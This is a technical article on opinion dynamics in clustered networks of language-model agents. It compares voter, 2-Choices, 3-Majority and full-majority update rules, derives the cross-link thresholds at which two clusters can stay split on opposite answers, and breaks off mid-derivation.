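# Do AI agents that copy their neighbours' majority answer settle into different local consensuses on clustered networks?

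## Agents on a network and what counts as a local consensus

Opinion dynamics is the study of how the views of many individuals change as they influence one another. Usually each individual, or agent, is a node in a network, and a link between two nodes means that each agent sees the other's current answer to some shared question. The agents repeatedly revise their answers by a local rule, meaning that each agent reacts only to its neighbours' answers and perhaps to its own last answer. Physicists have worked on such models since the 1970s, mostly with human societies in mind, and *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field at length. Groups of AI agents that read one another's messages fit the same description.

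A cluster is a group of agents with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network. If agents tend to go along with the majority of their neighbours, two clusters can plausibly settle on opposite answers, with nearly all the agents in each cluster agreeing. Each cluster then has a local consensus, even though the population as a whole does not agree. Much of the experimental work on language models rules out this outcome because it lets every agent interact with every other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, point out that real deployments are rarely so fully connected; on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents only, hundreds of thousands of agents organise into communities.

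### Two teams of fifty

Suppose 100 language-model agents work in two teams of 50. On a Tuesday, a client writes that the work is due "next Friday", and each agent must answer yes or no to whether the client means the Friday of this week. The message doesn't make this clear. We also assume that the model behind the agents is equally likely to choose either reading, although real models often favour one.

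Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, it sees its neighbours' latest answers in its prompt, for example 17 yes and 5 no, and answers again. It never sees the count for all 100 agents. Most of an agent's neighbours belong to its own team, and a few belong to the other.

Two papers study closely related setups. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tell each agent how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post, then ask whether it will share the post too. An agent that has shared a post cannot take it back. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), El, Paeng and colleagues have 32 agents answer two-option questions for eight rounds, with each agent reading short messages from its neighbours before it answers again. They note that common multi-agent designs fit the same template. In Mixture-of-Agents, for example, every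 agent reads every other agent's previous output, so the network has all possible links and therefore no clusters.

### Measuring how separate two clusters are

The stochastic block model is the standard way to generate networks with clusters. Abbe (2017), in *Community detection and stochastic block models*, calls it arguably the simplest model of a graph with communities. Computer scientists also call it the planted partition model. The version with two equal clusters, written G(2n, p, q), divides 2n agents into two clusters of n. It links each pair of agents independently, with probability p if both are in the same cluster and probability q otherwise, where q is no larger than p.

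The cross-link ratio r is the number of links an agent expects to have outside its cluster, divided by the number it expects inside. In G(2n, p, q),

r = q/p, and the cross-link share = r/(1 + r),

where the cross-link share is the fraction of an agent's links that leave its cluster.

For the two teams, n = 50, p = 0.4 and q = 0.04. An agent then has on average 49 × 0.4 = 19.6 (about 20) links to teammates and 50 × 0.04 = 2 links to the other team. The ratio r is 0.1 and the cross-link share is about 9%. Individual agents vary quite a lot. About 13%, six or seven per team, have no link to the other team, while two or three per team have five or more. Cruciani, Natale and Scornavacca (2018) remove this variation in *Distributed Community Detection via Metastability of the 2-Choices Dynamics* by giving every agent exactly a links inside its team and b outside, so that r = b/a.

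A ratio of 0.1 is realistic. Abbe fits the block model to 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election, and the fitted density of links between the two political camps is about a tenth of the density within them. Abbe also describes this data set as unusually well behaved, so many real networks will have less distinct clusters.

With more than two clusters, r and q/p differ. One of Abbe's illustrations has 1,000 nodes in five equal clusters, with link probabilities of 1/50 inside clusters and 1/1000 between them. Each node has on average about 4 links inside its cluster and 0.8 to the other four clusters combined, so r is 0.2, while q/p is only 0.05.

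When q = 0, the two teams are disconnected, so answers can't spread between them. When q = p, an agent is as likely to link to a member of the other team as to a teammate, so the division into teams has no effect on the network's structure. Shimizu and Shiraga (2019), in *Phase Transitions of Best-of-Two and Best-of-Three on Stochastic Block Models*, ask where between these extremes the behaviour changes. They measure it by the consensus time, which is the number of steps until every agent holds the same answer.

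### Consensus, split, disorder and slow mixing

Suppose someone stops the two teams after many rounds and counts the yes answers. Three of the possible outcomes look like this:

| State | Yes in team A | Yes in team B | Yes overall | If the rounds continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global consensus | 50 | 50 | 100 | Everyone keeps the same answer |
| Split | 48 | 3 | 51 | Each team keeps its own answer |
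| Persistent disorder | 26 | 24 | 50 | Neither team ever settles |

A split is a state in which nearly every agent agrees with its own cluster but the clusters hold different answers. Cruciani and colleagues define this formally, for two clusters of n agents each, as an "almost-clustered configuration". The larger camps in the two clusters must hold opposite answers, and each must outnumber the smaller camp in its cluster by at least n minus a term that grows like log n / log log n. As clusters grow, the permitted share of dissenters shrinks towards zero. The definition leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives no exact count for a team of 50. A cutoff of 45 out of 50 in each team is a sensible substitute, because 50 fair coin flips produce 45 or more of the same face only about four times in a billion.

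The split and disorder have nearly the same overall counts, so calling a population polarized doesn't distinguish between them. Starnini and colleagues note that most researchers call a population maximally polarized when it consists of two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale. With only two possible answers, any 50–50 population meets that description, wherever its members sit in the network. The split more closely matches consolidation, a political science concept in their review, in which opinions differ between groups defined by something other than the opinions. Here, the groups are the network clusters.

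In a disordered network, each agent may be undecided, so that asking it again could produce the other answer, or the agents may hold firm opinions that don't form a pattern across the network. El and colleagues can distinguish these cases because they sample every agent's vote five times per round. They call a community with weakly held opinions "indifferent" and one with strongly committed opposing camps "polarized". Such a polarized community need not be a split, since agents in the same cluster may belong to opposing camps.

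Slow mixing concerns speed, so it cannot be detected from a single count. The term comes from the theory of random processes. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) studies agents who usually choose the answer that suits their neighbours but sometimes err. Because of these errors, no configuration is final. Over a long enough time, the population visits every configuration and spends a fixed fraction of its time in each. The mixing time is how long it takes before those fractions describe the population well, whatever its starting point. If that time is very long, the fractions are a poor guide to what anyone will observe.

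A split can cause slow mixing, but so can a global consensus. If 100 agents all answer yes, errors may take a very long time to switch them to no. Slow fading of the starting answers' influence is therefore not enough to show a split. A population may also just be slow to agree. On grid-like networks, as Passaro and colleagues recall, consensus forms through local patches that gradually grow and merge. A snapshot taken halfway would look much like local consensus. Telling the two apart requires repeated observation of whether the borders between patches are moving.

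Experiments use working criteria to decide whether a population has reached consensus within a limited time. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) separates transient consensus, which occurs in at least one round, from stable consensus, which holds in each of the last 20 rounds of a 200-round run. Passaro and colleagues declare consensus once the recent rate of matching answers between interacting agents exceeds 0.98, and label a run "non-converged" if this doesn't happen within 100,000 rounds. Both criteria are reasonable for detecting global agreement, but "non-converged" can mean that the population split, stayed disordered or needed more time.

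### Update order, and how long "permanent" is

Under synchronous updating, all agents revise at the same time based on the previous round's answers, as when a program queries all 100 agents in parallel. Under one-at-a-time updating, the program picks one agent to revise, and the next agent it picks already sees the change. Starnini and colleagues count N single updates, for a population of N, as one unit of time. With 100 agents, 100 single updates therefore correspond to one synchronous round, and a lifetime in "steps" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of step is meant. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, use another schedule, in which they draw one link at random each round and the two agents it connects choose simultaneously.

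Whether agents update together or one at a time can change the outcome. Suppose two agents see only each other, one answers yes and the other no, and each copies the answer it sees. They swap answers forever if they update together, but agree after the first update if they take turns. El and colleagues mention oscillation as a possible artefact of synchronous rounds, though they report similar results with asynchronous updates.

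Suppose every agent in team A answers yes, every agent in team B answers no, and each agent has 20 links within its team and 2 to the other team. Whether this split can ever end depends on the rule agents use to update their answers. If each agent adopts the answer most of its neighbours give, the split is permanent, because 20 of its neighbours share its answer and only 2 don't, so no agent ever changes.

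Suppose instead that each agent looks at two randomly chosen neighbours, possibly the same one twice, and switches only if both give the other answer. In each round, an agent has a (2/22)² = 1/121 chance, a little under 1%, of drawing the other team's answer twice. Most agents that switch soon draw two teammates who haven't, and switch back. But a great many agents could switch in the same round. Once all 100 agents give the same answer, none can draw the other one, so no agent switches again. Cruciani and colleagues, who analyse this rule, point out that the two unanimous states are its only absorbing states, meaning states the process cannot leave, and that it eventually reaches one of them.

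A state is metastable if it is certain to end eventually but lasts so long that an observer sees it as permanent. Auletta and colleagues make this precise using a tolerance ε and a duration T. A probability distribution over configurations is metastable if a population that starts from it stays within distance ε of it for at least T steps. This definition allows individual agents to keep changing while the overall pattern persists. In the split just described, one or two agents may defect in any round, rarely the same ones, while the split between the teams remains. If the agents must finish their task by Friday, a split that would dissolve after a billion rounds has the same effect as a permanent one.

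### When a split does harm

In the example, team A prepares to deliver in three days and team B in ten. If their parts have to fit together, the project fails even though each team is internally consistent and both readings of "next Friday" are plausible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such cases incompatible strategies and gives the example of driving on the left or the right, where either convention keeps drivers safe as long as everyone follows the same one. In a small experiment from the same paper, one copy of GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the US, and another to yield by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without the specialised training. The mismatch came from training rather than from copying neighbours, so the experiment is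 evidence about the harm incompatible conventions can cause, not about how a split arises.

A split over a fact is worse in one way. If the client had a particular Friday in mind, at least one team is wrong, and its members take false comfort from the agreement of 20 teammates.

Agents that can talk to each other still have to notice a disagreement before they can settle it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects better communication to reduce such failures, and notes that when agents share a goal, one of them can announce a choice for the rest to follow. But in a split, an agent with 20 agreeing neighbours and 2 dissenting ones has little reason to suspect that half the population disagrees with it.

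Many splits are harmless. If two teams of agents name their temporary files differently but never exchange files, two local conventions work as well as one. A split may even be useful. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe conventions as arbitrary but collectively adopted behaviours. They list stable specialization among what a designer might want, and suggest that fragmented networks could be used to generate diverging opinions. Whether a split is a problem depends on whether the clusters will later have to act on a common answer.

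The mathematical theory of splits assumes that every agent follows the same given update rule in every round. Language models have no such rule. Their responses depend on the wording of the prompt, the history they retain, their learned preferences and random sampling, so Saab and Abdallah say that they use classical consensus theory "diagnostically, not literally". Baumann and Starnini found that, even with the same fraction of neighbours on one side, an agent's response changed with the number of contacts and the content of the post. A theorem about a copying rule therefore applies to the two teams only to the extent that their response curve, the probability of a yes as a function of how many neighbours say yes, has a similar shape.

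## Copying one neighbour versus following a majority

Suppose 12 of an agent's 20 neighbours currently answer yes. An agent that copies one neighbour at random will answer yes 60% of the time, while one that follows the majority will answer yes every time. Over many rounds, this difference determines whether two teams with few links between them can keep opposite answers. The teams' answers blend within a few rounds if agents copy a random neighbour, but can stay split forever if agents follow the majority.

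### One update under four rules

Mathematicians have mostly studied four rules. For the agent with 12 yes neighbours out of 20, they work like this:

- Under the voter rule, the agent copies one randomly chosen neighbour, so it answers yes with probability 0.6.
- Under the 2-Choices rule, the one Cruciani and colleagues analyse, it samples two neighbours and adopts their answer if they agree. Both say yes with probability 0.36 and both say no with probability 0.16. The other 48% of the time it keeps its own answer. Its chance of answering yes next is therefore 0.84 if it already says yes and 0.36 if it says no.
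- Under the 3-Majority rule, it samples three neighbours and adopts the majority answer among them. Three yeses have probability 0.216 and exactly two have probability 0.432, which makes 0.648.
- Under the full-majority rule, it counts all 20 neighbours and answers yes for certain.

The voter rule is the oldest rule of this form. *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) recounts that Clifford and Sudbury introduced it as a model of competition between species and that it got its present name later. The survey also distinguishes two versions of the full-majority rule, which differ only when an agent's neighbours tie. If a tied agent keeps its answer, any network of n agents with two-way links settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle within O(n²) rounds. If a tied agent flips a coin, some networks take exponentially long to settle.

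If x is the fraction of neighbours saying yes, the response curve of the voter rule is x. For 3-Majority it is x³ + 3x²(1 − x), which simplifies to 3x² − 2x³. For full majority it is a step from 0 to 1 at one half. The 2-Choices rule needs two curves because the agent's own answer matters. The curve is x² for an agent that currently says no and 1 − (1 − x)² for one that currently says yes.

| Neighbours saying yes | Voter | 3-Majority | 2-Choices, agent now says no | 2-Choices, agent now says yes | Full majority |
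|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 9% | 51% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | tie |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 36% | 84% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 49% | 91% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 81% | 99% | 100% |

The voter curve is a straight line. The 3-Majority curve is S-shaped, below the line when fewer than half the neighbours say yes and above it when more than half do. Its slope at the midpoint is 1.5, compared with 1 for the voter curve. As the sample grows, the majority curve gets steeper and approaches the step. A formula in *Quasi-majority Functional Voting on Expander Graphs* (Shimizu and Shiraga, 2020) gives a midpoint slope of about 2.2 for an agent that follows the majority of seven sampled neighbours.

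### What each rule does to a lead

The first case is a single well-mixed cluster, where every agent's neighbours are a fair sample of the whole cluster. If a share x of the agents says yes, what share should we expect to say yes after one round?

Shimizu and Shiraga's 2020 paper answers this for all four rules at once. Let f(x) be the probability that an agent abandons its answer for the other one when a fraction x of its neighbours hold that other one. The expected new share is

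H(x) = x[1 − f(1 − x)] + (1 − x)f(x),

where the first term counts the yes agents that stay and the second the no agents that switch. For the voter rule f(x) = x, and everything cancels to H(x) = x. The expected share doesn't move, whatever it is. For 2-Choices f(x) = x², which gives 3x² − 2x³. This is exactly the 3-Majority curve, so the two rules have the same average effect on a cluster even though individual agents behave differently.

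Under 3-Majority or 2-Choices, any lead tends to grow. Without random fluctuations, a cluster that starts at 60% yes would go to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8% in six rounds. Full majority would get there in one round. Under the voter rule, the expected share is still 60% after a thousand rounds.

In a cluster of voters, the number of yes answers rises and falls at random until everyone agrees, after which it can't change. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) show in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* that on a complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, the probability of ending in unanimous yes equals the initial share of yes answers. A cluster of 50 that starts with 30 yes answers therefore ends in unanimous no 40% of the time. Under 3-Majority, the initial majority would win from the same start more than 90% of the time, by a rough calculation. For large clusters of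 n agents, Shimizu and Shiraga (2025) prove in *3-Majority and 2-Choices with Many Opinions* that the leading answer almost always wins if its lead is well above √(n log n) agents.

Copying one neighbour is also a slow way to reach consensus. Starting from an even split, it takes n ln 2 time units on average, or about 35 for 50 agents that update one at a time. If all agents update together, consensus takes roughly twice as many rounds, because simultaneous copying produces only half as much random movement per round. Under 2-Choices and 3-Majority, consensus time grows only like log n.

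Majority rules can be faster than copying one neighbour even when their agents read fewer answers, because the drift comes from an agent needing two matching answers before it switches. In an example from Shimizu and Shiraga's 2020 paper, each agent applies 2-Choices only 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It reads 0.8 answers per round on average, fewer than a voter does, yet consensus on a densely linked random network still takes only order log n rounds.

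Many questions have more than two possible answers. With several answers, the expected next share of an answer with share α is α(1 + α − γ), where γ is the sum of the squares of all the shares. An answer grows on average if its share exceeds γ and shrinks otherwise, and 2-Choices and 3-Majority again have the same expectation. They can still differ greatly in speed. D'Archivio (2026), in *Consensus Time in 3-Majority and 2-Choices*, proves that on a complete network the 2-Choices consensus time is about 1/m, where m is the largest initial share. For 3-Majority it is the smaller of 1/m and √n. (Both results ignore logarithmic factors.)

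The gap is easiest to see when 50 agents start with 50 different answers. A 2-Choices agent can then find two matching answers only by sampling the same neighbour twice, which happens one time in 50, so almost no agents switch. A 3-Majority agent that sees three different answers adopts one of them at random, so answers start to disappear immediately. Agents answering an open-ended question would plausibly show the same gap, with those that switch only after seeing agreement taking much longer to start switching.

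### The voter rule on two clusters

Now add the second team. A voter copies someone outside its cluster with probability r/(1 + r), the cross-link share. If the yes shares in the two clusters are x_A and x_B, a voter in cluster A answers yes next round with probability

(x_A + r·x_B)/(1 + r),

and the formula for B has the two shares swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

new difference = old difference × (1 − r)/(1 + r).

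The average of the two shares stays the same while the gap between the clusters closes. *Find Your Place* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2015) derives the same factor for a related process in which each agent replaces its number with the average of its neighbours' numbers. The factor is 1 − 2b/d, where each agent has b links outside its cluster and d links in total. Under the voter rule, each agent copies one neighbour at random instead of averaging, but the expected values follow the same equation.

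At r = 0.1 the factor is 0.818, so the expected gap halves every 3.5 rounds. At r = 0.01 it halves every 35 rounds. For small r the half-life is close to 0.35/r rounds, so cutting the cross-links to a tenth makes the gap last ten times as long.

Suppose r = 0.1 and the two teams of 50 start with everyone in A answering yes and no one in B doing so. We expect about 45 yes answers in A and 5 in B after one round, and about 28 and 22 after ten. After twenty rounds, the gap is smaller than the random fluctuations. A voter population connected as in the example would therefore lose its split well before a 20-round job finished.

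The other rules preserve the split much better from the same start. In the first round, each draw by an agent in A has a 1/11 chance of sampling the other team. The expected number of agents in A that switch is 4.5 under the voter rule, 1.2 under 3-Majority, 0.4 under 2-Choices and zero under full majority. Later rounds matter more than these first switches. Under the voter rule, agents who hold their cluster's majority answer copy dissenters as often, on average, as dissenters copy them, so copying within the cluster doesn't remove the imported answers, and they accumulate. Under a majority rule, most dissenters switch back, and the split holds as long as r is below a threshold, which Shimizu and Shiraga put at 1/7 for 3-Majority and √5 − 2 (about 0.24) for 2-Choices.

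Once the gap has closed, voters still have to reach a consensus, and this takes far longer. Sood and colleagues illustrate both stages with a simulation of two cliques, which are clusters in which every agent is linked to every other. Each clique has 10,000 agents, and each agent has 100 links to the other clique, so r is 0.01. The cliques started with opposite answers. The share of agents holding a given answer became about the same in both cliques after about 100 time units, or roughly three half-lives. The two shares then rose and fell together until the population reached consensus at 6,437 time units. For most of the run, both cliques contained a similar mix of answers, which is persistent disorder rather than a split between cliques.

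### Why voters can still disagree by cluster for a while

In a pair of voter clusters, random wandering pushes each cluster towards its own consensus over a time of order n, while copying across the border pulls the clusters together over a time of order 1/r. If r is well below 1/n, each cluster becomes nearly unanimous before the other has much effect on it.

In each round, about nr agents per cluster copy someone from the other cluster, so r = 1/n means about one such agent per cluster per round. This setup closely resembles Wright's island model from biology, in which subgroups breed among themselves except for a certain proportion of migrants, as Gastner and Ishida (2019) note in *Voter model on networks partitioned into two cliques of arbitrary sizes*.

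If both clusters begin evenly divided, each is equally likely to end at yes or no, so they settle on opposite answers about half the time. Masuda (2014), in *Voter model on the two-clique graph*, gives an intuitive account of how such a disagreement ends:

1. Eventually an agent copies a neighbour in the other clique, and becomes the only dissenter among n.
2. The voter rule has no drift, so this lone answer takes over the clique with probability only 1/n. Otherwise it dies out quickly, in a time of order log n.
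3. The cliques return to their opposite consensuses and wait for the next arrival. On average it takes about n arrivals before one succeeds.

If each agent has C cross-links on average, this gives a consensus time of order n/C when C is below one. Strictly, the argument requires cross-links weaker than ordinary ones can be, because a clique would have to settle before any cross-link was used. Masuda therefore confirms the result with a different method, tracing each agent's answer back through the neighbours it came from. These histories behave like random walkers that merge when they meet, and the population has reached consensus once they all trace back to one source. The last two walkers take the longest to meet, particularly if they are in opposite cliques with few links between them.

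The consensus time therefore stays of order n for most levels of connectivity, and rises to order n² only when the number of cross-links in the whole network stays constant as the cliques grow. Masuda checked this with 1,000 runs per setting on cliques of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. The slowdown began at about one cross-link per agent, or r = 1/n for cliques. Above that level, two cliques took about as long as one complete network of the same total size. Masuda concludes that community structure has a fairly limited effect on voters, and considers links sparse enough to cause a large delay unrealistic for social networks. That seems right for people, but it is less clear for teams of software agents, because a designer can easily give two large teams a single shared channel.

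Gastner and Ishida calculate how long disagreement lasts on average between cliques that start with opposite answers. For equal cliques of n agents each, joined by X cross-links, their formula reduces to n²/(2X) when X is much smaller than n. Two fully linked teams of 50 would disagree for about 250 time units with five links between them, and 1,250 with a single link. The first figure is roughly seven times as long as one such team needs to reach internal agreement from an even split. An experimenter who stopped after 200 rounds, as Saab and Abdallah did, would often see what looks like a stable split.

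So observing local consensus doesn't by itself show that agents follow a majority. Two features of voter splits would help to tell the cases apart. First, they need extremely sparse cross-links and don't survive at r = 0.1. Second, their lifetime grows slowly with size. Doubling both teams while keeping the same few links makes a voter split last four times as long, whereas for majority rules below the threshold the lifetime can grow exponentially. On a complete network, 3-Majority reaches consensus much faster than the voter rule, but Shimizu and Shiraga point out that on clustered networks it can be exponentially slower.

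### Unequal clusters and the direction of copying

More cross-links bring voters to consensus sooner or make little difference when the two cliques are the same size, but they can delay consensus when the sizes differ. Gastner and Ishida simulated 1,000 voters in a clique of 900 and a clique of 100, again starting with opposite answers. As they added cross-links, the average consensus time first fell and then rose. Removing about 98% of the cross-links from a complete network shortened the average consensus time by about 76%. If the cliques' relative sizes stay fixed, the number of cross-links that gives the fastest consensus grows like N^(3/2), where N is the total number of agents, or like √N per agent.

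The explanation is the small clique's influence. Under the voter rule, an agent's influence on the final answer is proportional to its number of links. When cross-links are rare, each member of the large clique has about nine times as many links as each member of the small one, and the small clique's answer wins at most 2% of the time. In a complete network, all agents have equal influence, and the small clique's answer wins 10% of the time. Consensus takes longer when the outcome is less certain. With few cross-links, the small clique mostly adopts the large clique's answer, provided there are enough cross-links for that answer to reach it.

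Unequal splits also end much sooner. With five cross-links among 100 agents, the formula gives about 20 time units for a 90–10 split, compared with 250 for a 50–50 split. If agents behave like voters, most long-lived disagreements should be between clusters of similar size.

These results assume that an agent copies a neighbour's answer. Agents could instead send their answer to a random neighbour, who adopts it. Ishida, Oborny and Gastner (2021), in *Agent-based neutral competition in two-community networks*, compare these two schemes with a third, in which one end of a random link copies the other. They use stochastic block models, so their clusters need not be cliques. The three schemes are equivalent in networks where all agents have the same number of links, but can favour different answers in other networks.

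Suppose teams A and B each have 50 agents, and every agent has 2 links to the other team. Members of A also have 20 links to teammates, while members of B have only 10. The teams start with opposite answers. By Ishida and colleagues' formula, A's answer wins 65% of the time if agents read from neighbours, because A's members have more links and so are read more often. If agents send instead, A's answer wins only 35% of the time, because its members receive answers more often and so change theirs more often. If links are picked at random, each team's answer wins 50% of the time. In one of their more extreme examples, 100 agents have no links among themselves but are all linked to every member of a clique of 150. Under sending, the smaller group's answer won 52.6% of simulated runs.

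## How many links between clusters a split can survive

Under 3-Majority, the two teams of 50 can stay split because their ratio of cross-team links to within-team links is 0.1, below the threshold of 1/7. For an agent with 20 links to teammates, the threshold is about 2.9 links to the other team, so a split can survive two cross-team links per agent but not three.

### Deriving the threshold for 3-Majority

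The algebra is simpler with average opinions than with yes shares. Count each yes as +1 and each no as −1, so that a team's average opinion m runs from −1 (everyone says no) to +1 (everyone says yes). A yes share of x corresponds to m = 2x − 1, and the 3-Majority response curve 3x² − 2x³ becomes

g(v) = (3v − v³)/2,

where v is the average opinion among an agent's neighbours and g(v) is the agent's expected opinion in the next round.

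An agent in team A samples from both teams, with team B weighted by r. If we ignore random fluctuations, the two averages change as follows:

new m_A = g((m_A + r·m_B)/(1 + r)),

new m_B = g((m_B + r·m_A)/(1 + r)).

Shimizu and Shiraga study this same map in slightly different coordinates.

Next we look for a balanced split, where m_A = s and m_B = −s and neither changes. Agents in A then see an average opinion of us, where u = (1 − r)/(1 + r). (The gap between two teams of voters shrinks by this same factor each round.) The split stays where it is if s = g(us), which gives

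s² = (3u − 2)/u³.

This has a positive solution only if u is above 2/3, which means r is below 1/5. At r = 0.1, s is 0.911, so about 48 of the 50 agents in each team agree with their own team. Most of the others happened to sample too many dissenters or outsiders.

A balanced split can exist and still be unstable, because real populations fluctuate around it. If both teams' majorities weaken by the same amount, they recover for any r below 1/5. The dangerous fluctuations move both teams towards the same answer. Suppose both averages rise by a small amount ε. Every agent now sees an average that is higher by ε, whichever team it is in. After one round, the push has become ε times the slope of g at us. That slope is 3(1 − u²s²)/2, and substituting the value of s² turns it into

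growth factor per round = 6r/(1 − r).

The factor equals 1 at r = 1/7, a cross-link share of 12.5%. A common push dies out when r is below this value and grows when r is above it. At r = 0.1 the factor is 0.67, so the push halves in under two rounds.

A common push can break the split because it makes the teams unequal. A push towards yes makes team A more unanimous and team B less so, so A puts more pressure on B and B puts less on A. Each team's own majority counteracts this by continually converting its dissenters back. At r = 1/7 the two effects are equally strong.

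When r is between 1/7 and 1/5, the balanced split still exists, but any small lead for one answer grows until one team converts the other. This can be slow at first. With three cross-links per agent (r = 0.15), the lead grows by only 6% per round. When r is above 1/5, there is no balanced split, and the teams' answers blend before a common majority takes over.

Agreement within each team stays high even when a split is close to the threshold, so it gives little warning. Just below r = 1/7, about 88% of each team still agrees with its own side, compared with 96% at r = 0.1.

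The same equations show how large a disturbance a split can survive. At r = 0.1 they have an unstable solution with 98% yes in team A and 31% yes in team B. So if team A is almost unanimous, team B can go from 2 yes answers to about 15 and still be expected to recover. The overall majority therefore need not win. If 60 of the 100 agents start with yes, all 50 in team A and ten in team B, then on average team B returns to no and the split persists.

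### 2-Choices and larger samples

Under 2-Choices an agent's own answer matters, so the update needs both the team's current average m and the average v that its members see:

new m = v + m(1 − v²)/2.

The same steps give a balanced split with s² = (2u − 1)/u², which exists for r below 1/3. A common push now grows by a factor of 4r/(1 − r²) per round. Setting this to 1 gives r² + 4r − 1 = 0, so

r* = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.236,

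a cross-link share of 19.1%. For agents with 20 links to teammates, the limit is 4.7 cross-links each.

2-Choices and 3-Majority have the same average effect on a single cluster, but they differ when there are two. If a 2-Choices agent samples one neighbour from each cluster and the two disagree with each other, it keeps its current answer, which is usually its own cluster's answer. A 3-Majority agent in the same position draws a third neighbour, who may also be from the other cluster.

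A split can also survive more links between clusters when each agent samples more neighbours. The calculation used for 3-Majority gives thresholds of about r = 0.22 for five neighbours and 0.27 for seven. The political blogs in Abbe's data have a ratio of about 0.1, below all of these thresholds. If the bloggers had followed any of these rules, the two camps could have kept opposite answers for a very long time.

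### What the theorems guarantee

The derivation so far tracks averages only. Shimizu and Shiraga prove that large random networks behave in the same way. Their theorems concern the two-cluster network G(2n, p, q) with synchronous updates. The ratio r = q/p stays constant as n grows, and p must be much larger than log n / n, which makes each cluster connected. With r* = 1/7 for 3-Majority and √5 − 2 for 2-Choices:

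- If r > r*, the population reaches consensus within order log log n + log n / log(np) steps from every starting configuration in which one answer leads by a number of agents proportional to n.
- If r < r*, there is a starting configuration, also with a lead proportional to n, from which consensus takes at least exp(Cn) steps, for some positive constant C.

Each statement holds with probability approaching 1 as n grows, over the choice of network and the agents' random samples. If p and q are constants, so that agents link to a fixed fraction of the population, a stronger result holds above the threshold, where the population reaches consensus within order log n steps from any start, even an exact tie.

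The result below the threshold applies only to some starting configurations. For example, if both teams start at 90% yes, they soon agree on yes however few cross-links they have. The result also does not cover whether a population that starts from random answers ends up split, or how long such a split lasts.

The proof compares the random process with the map that describes its average behaviour, and classifies the map's fixed points by the behaviour near them. Below the threshold, a balanced split is a sink, meaning that nearby states move towards it. Once the population is close to this split, the chance of leaving the surrounding region in any one round is exponentially small in n. Earlier work on 2-Choices by Cruciani, Natale and Scornavacca required r to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. The newer result allows r to stay constant as n grows, which matters for realistic networks.

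For teams of 50, however, the theorems guarantee very little. After t rounds, the proof bounds the gap between yes shares and their predicted averages by C^t times (1/√(np) + √(log n / n)). With n = 50 and p = 0.4, the term in brackets is already about 0.5, half the full range of a share. The thresholds are probably still a good guide to which way small teams tend to move, but a team of 50 can cross the boundary by chance much sooner than a team of 5,000.

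### Full majority and gridlock

Under full majority, a split between unanimous clusters is permanent as long as fewer than 50% of each agent's links go outside its cluster, whether the agents update together or one at a time.

The condition applies to each agent, so a low average ratio doesn't quite guarantee that the split survives. In the two teams as generated, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.04, the chance that any of the 100 agents has more links outside its team than inside is well under one in ten thousand. If q were 0.2, r would be 0.5, and we should expect about one such agent. That agent would switch to the other team's answer, which could cause a teammate with nearly balanced links to switch too.

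Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, count the states in which full-majority agents get stuck. They call such a state a strict gridlock colouring. It contains at least two different answers, and each agent's answer is more common among its neighbours than any other. A complete network has no such colouring. In a connected network of three or more agents, at least three agents must hold each answer in a gridlock, so n agents can't be stuck on more than n/3 different answers.

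Two of their networks show that where the cross-links go can matter as much as how many there are. Both have 25 agents in five fully linked groups of five. In each group, one member has no outside links, and the other four each have four links inside the group and four outside. Four links join each pair of groups. Methods that find clusters by comparing link densities can hardly distinguish the two networks, yet when agents have two possible answers, one network has 20 gridlocks and the other has none.

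The difference comes from how each agent's four outside links are distributed:

- In the network with 20 gridlocks, an agent with outside links has one to each of the other groups. Its four groupmates outvote the outsiders as long as one other group shares their answer. Any division of the groups into two and three therefore gets stuck, and there are 20 ways to assign the answers like this.
- In the network with none, each such agent has two links to each of two groups, and its groupmates cover the remaining two. A group then needs allies on both sides, which means at least two other groups with the same answer. Both answers would need three groups each, but there are only five groups.

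When agents have about as many links outside their cluster as inside, you can't predict from r alone whether a split will hold under full majority. When every agent clearly has more links inside, the placement of the links no longer matters, and any split in which each cluster agrees on one answer will hold. With two answers and five clusters, there are 30 such splits.

Some populations neither reach consensus nor settle. Jones and Winkeler give the example of an agent between two groups stuck on opposite answers. If the agent has equally many neighbours in each group, neither answer is better for it, and it may keep switching while the other agents don't change.

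Under synchronous updating, full majority can also end in a repeating cycle. *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (2026) cites a theorem by Goles and Olivos that limits such a cycle to two states. Clusters with more links between them than inside can produce one. Suppose a group of writers mostly reads reviewers, and the reviewers mostly read writers. If all the writers start with yes and all the reviewers with no, the groups swap answers every round. A single snapshot, or a series taken every second round, would look exactly like a split.

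A split's permanence also depends on the links staying fixed. Dumitriu, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models*, redraw the network every round so that agents link mostly to others who currently share their answer. They find that if one camp is sufficiently larger than the other, it still takes over in polynomial time.

### A small cluster facing a fixed majority

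A small team linked to a much larger population has little influence on it, so we can treat the outsiders as a majority that always gives the opposite answer. We can then ask how many outside links the team can have before it switches to their answer.

Let c be the team's cross-link share and x the share of its members who hold the team's answer. Under 3-Majority, an agent sees that answer in a fraction y = (1 − c)x of its samples. The team holds its position if x = 3y² − 2y³. Replacing x with y/(1 − c) and dividing by y gives

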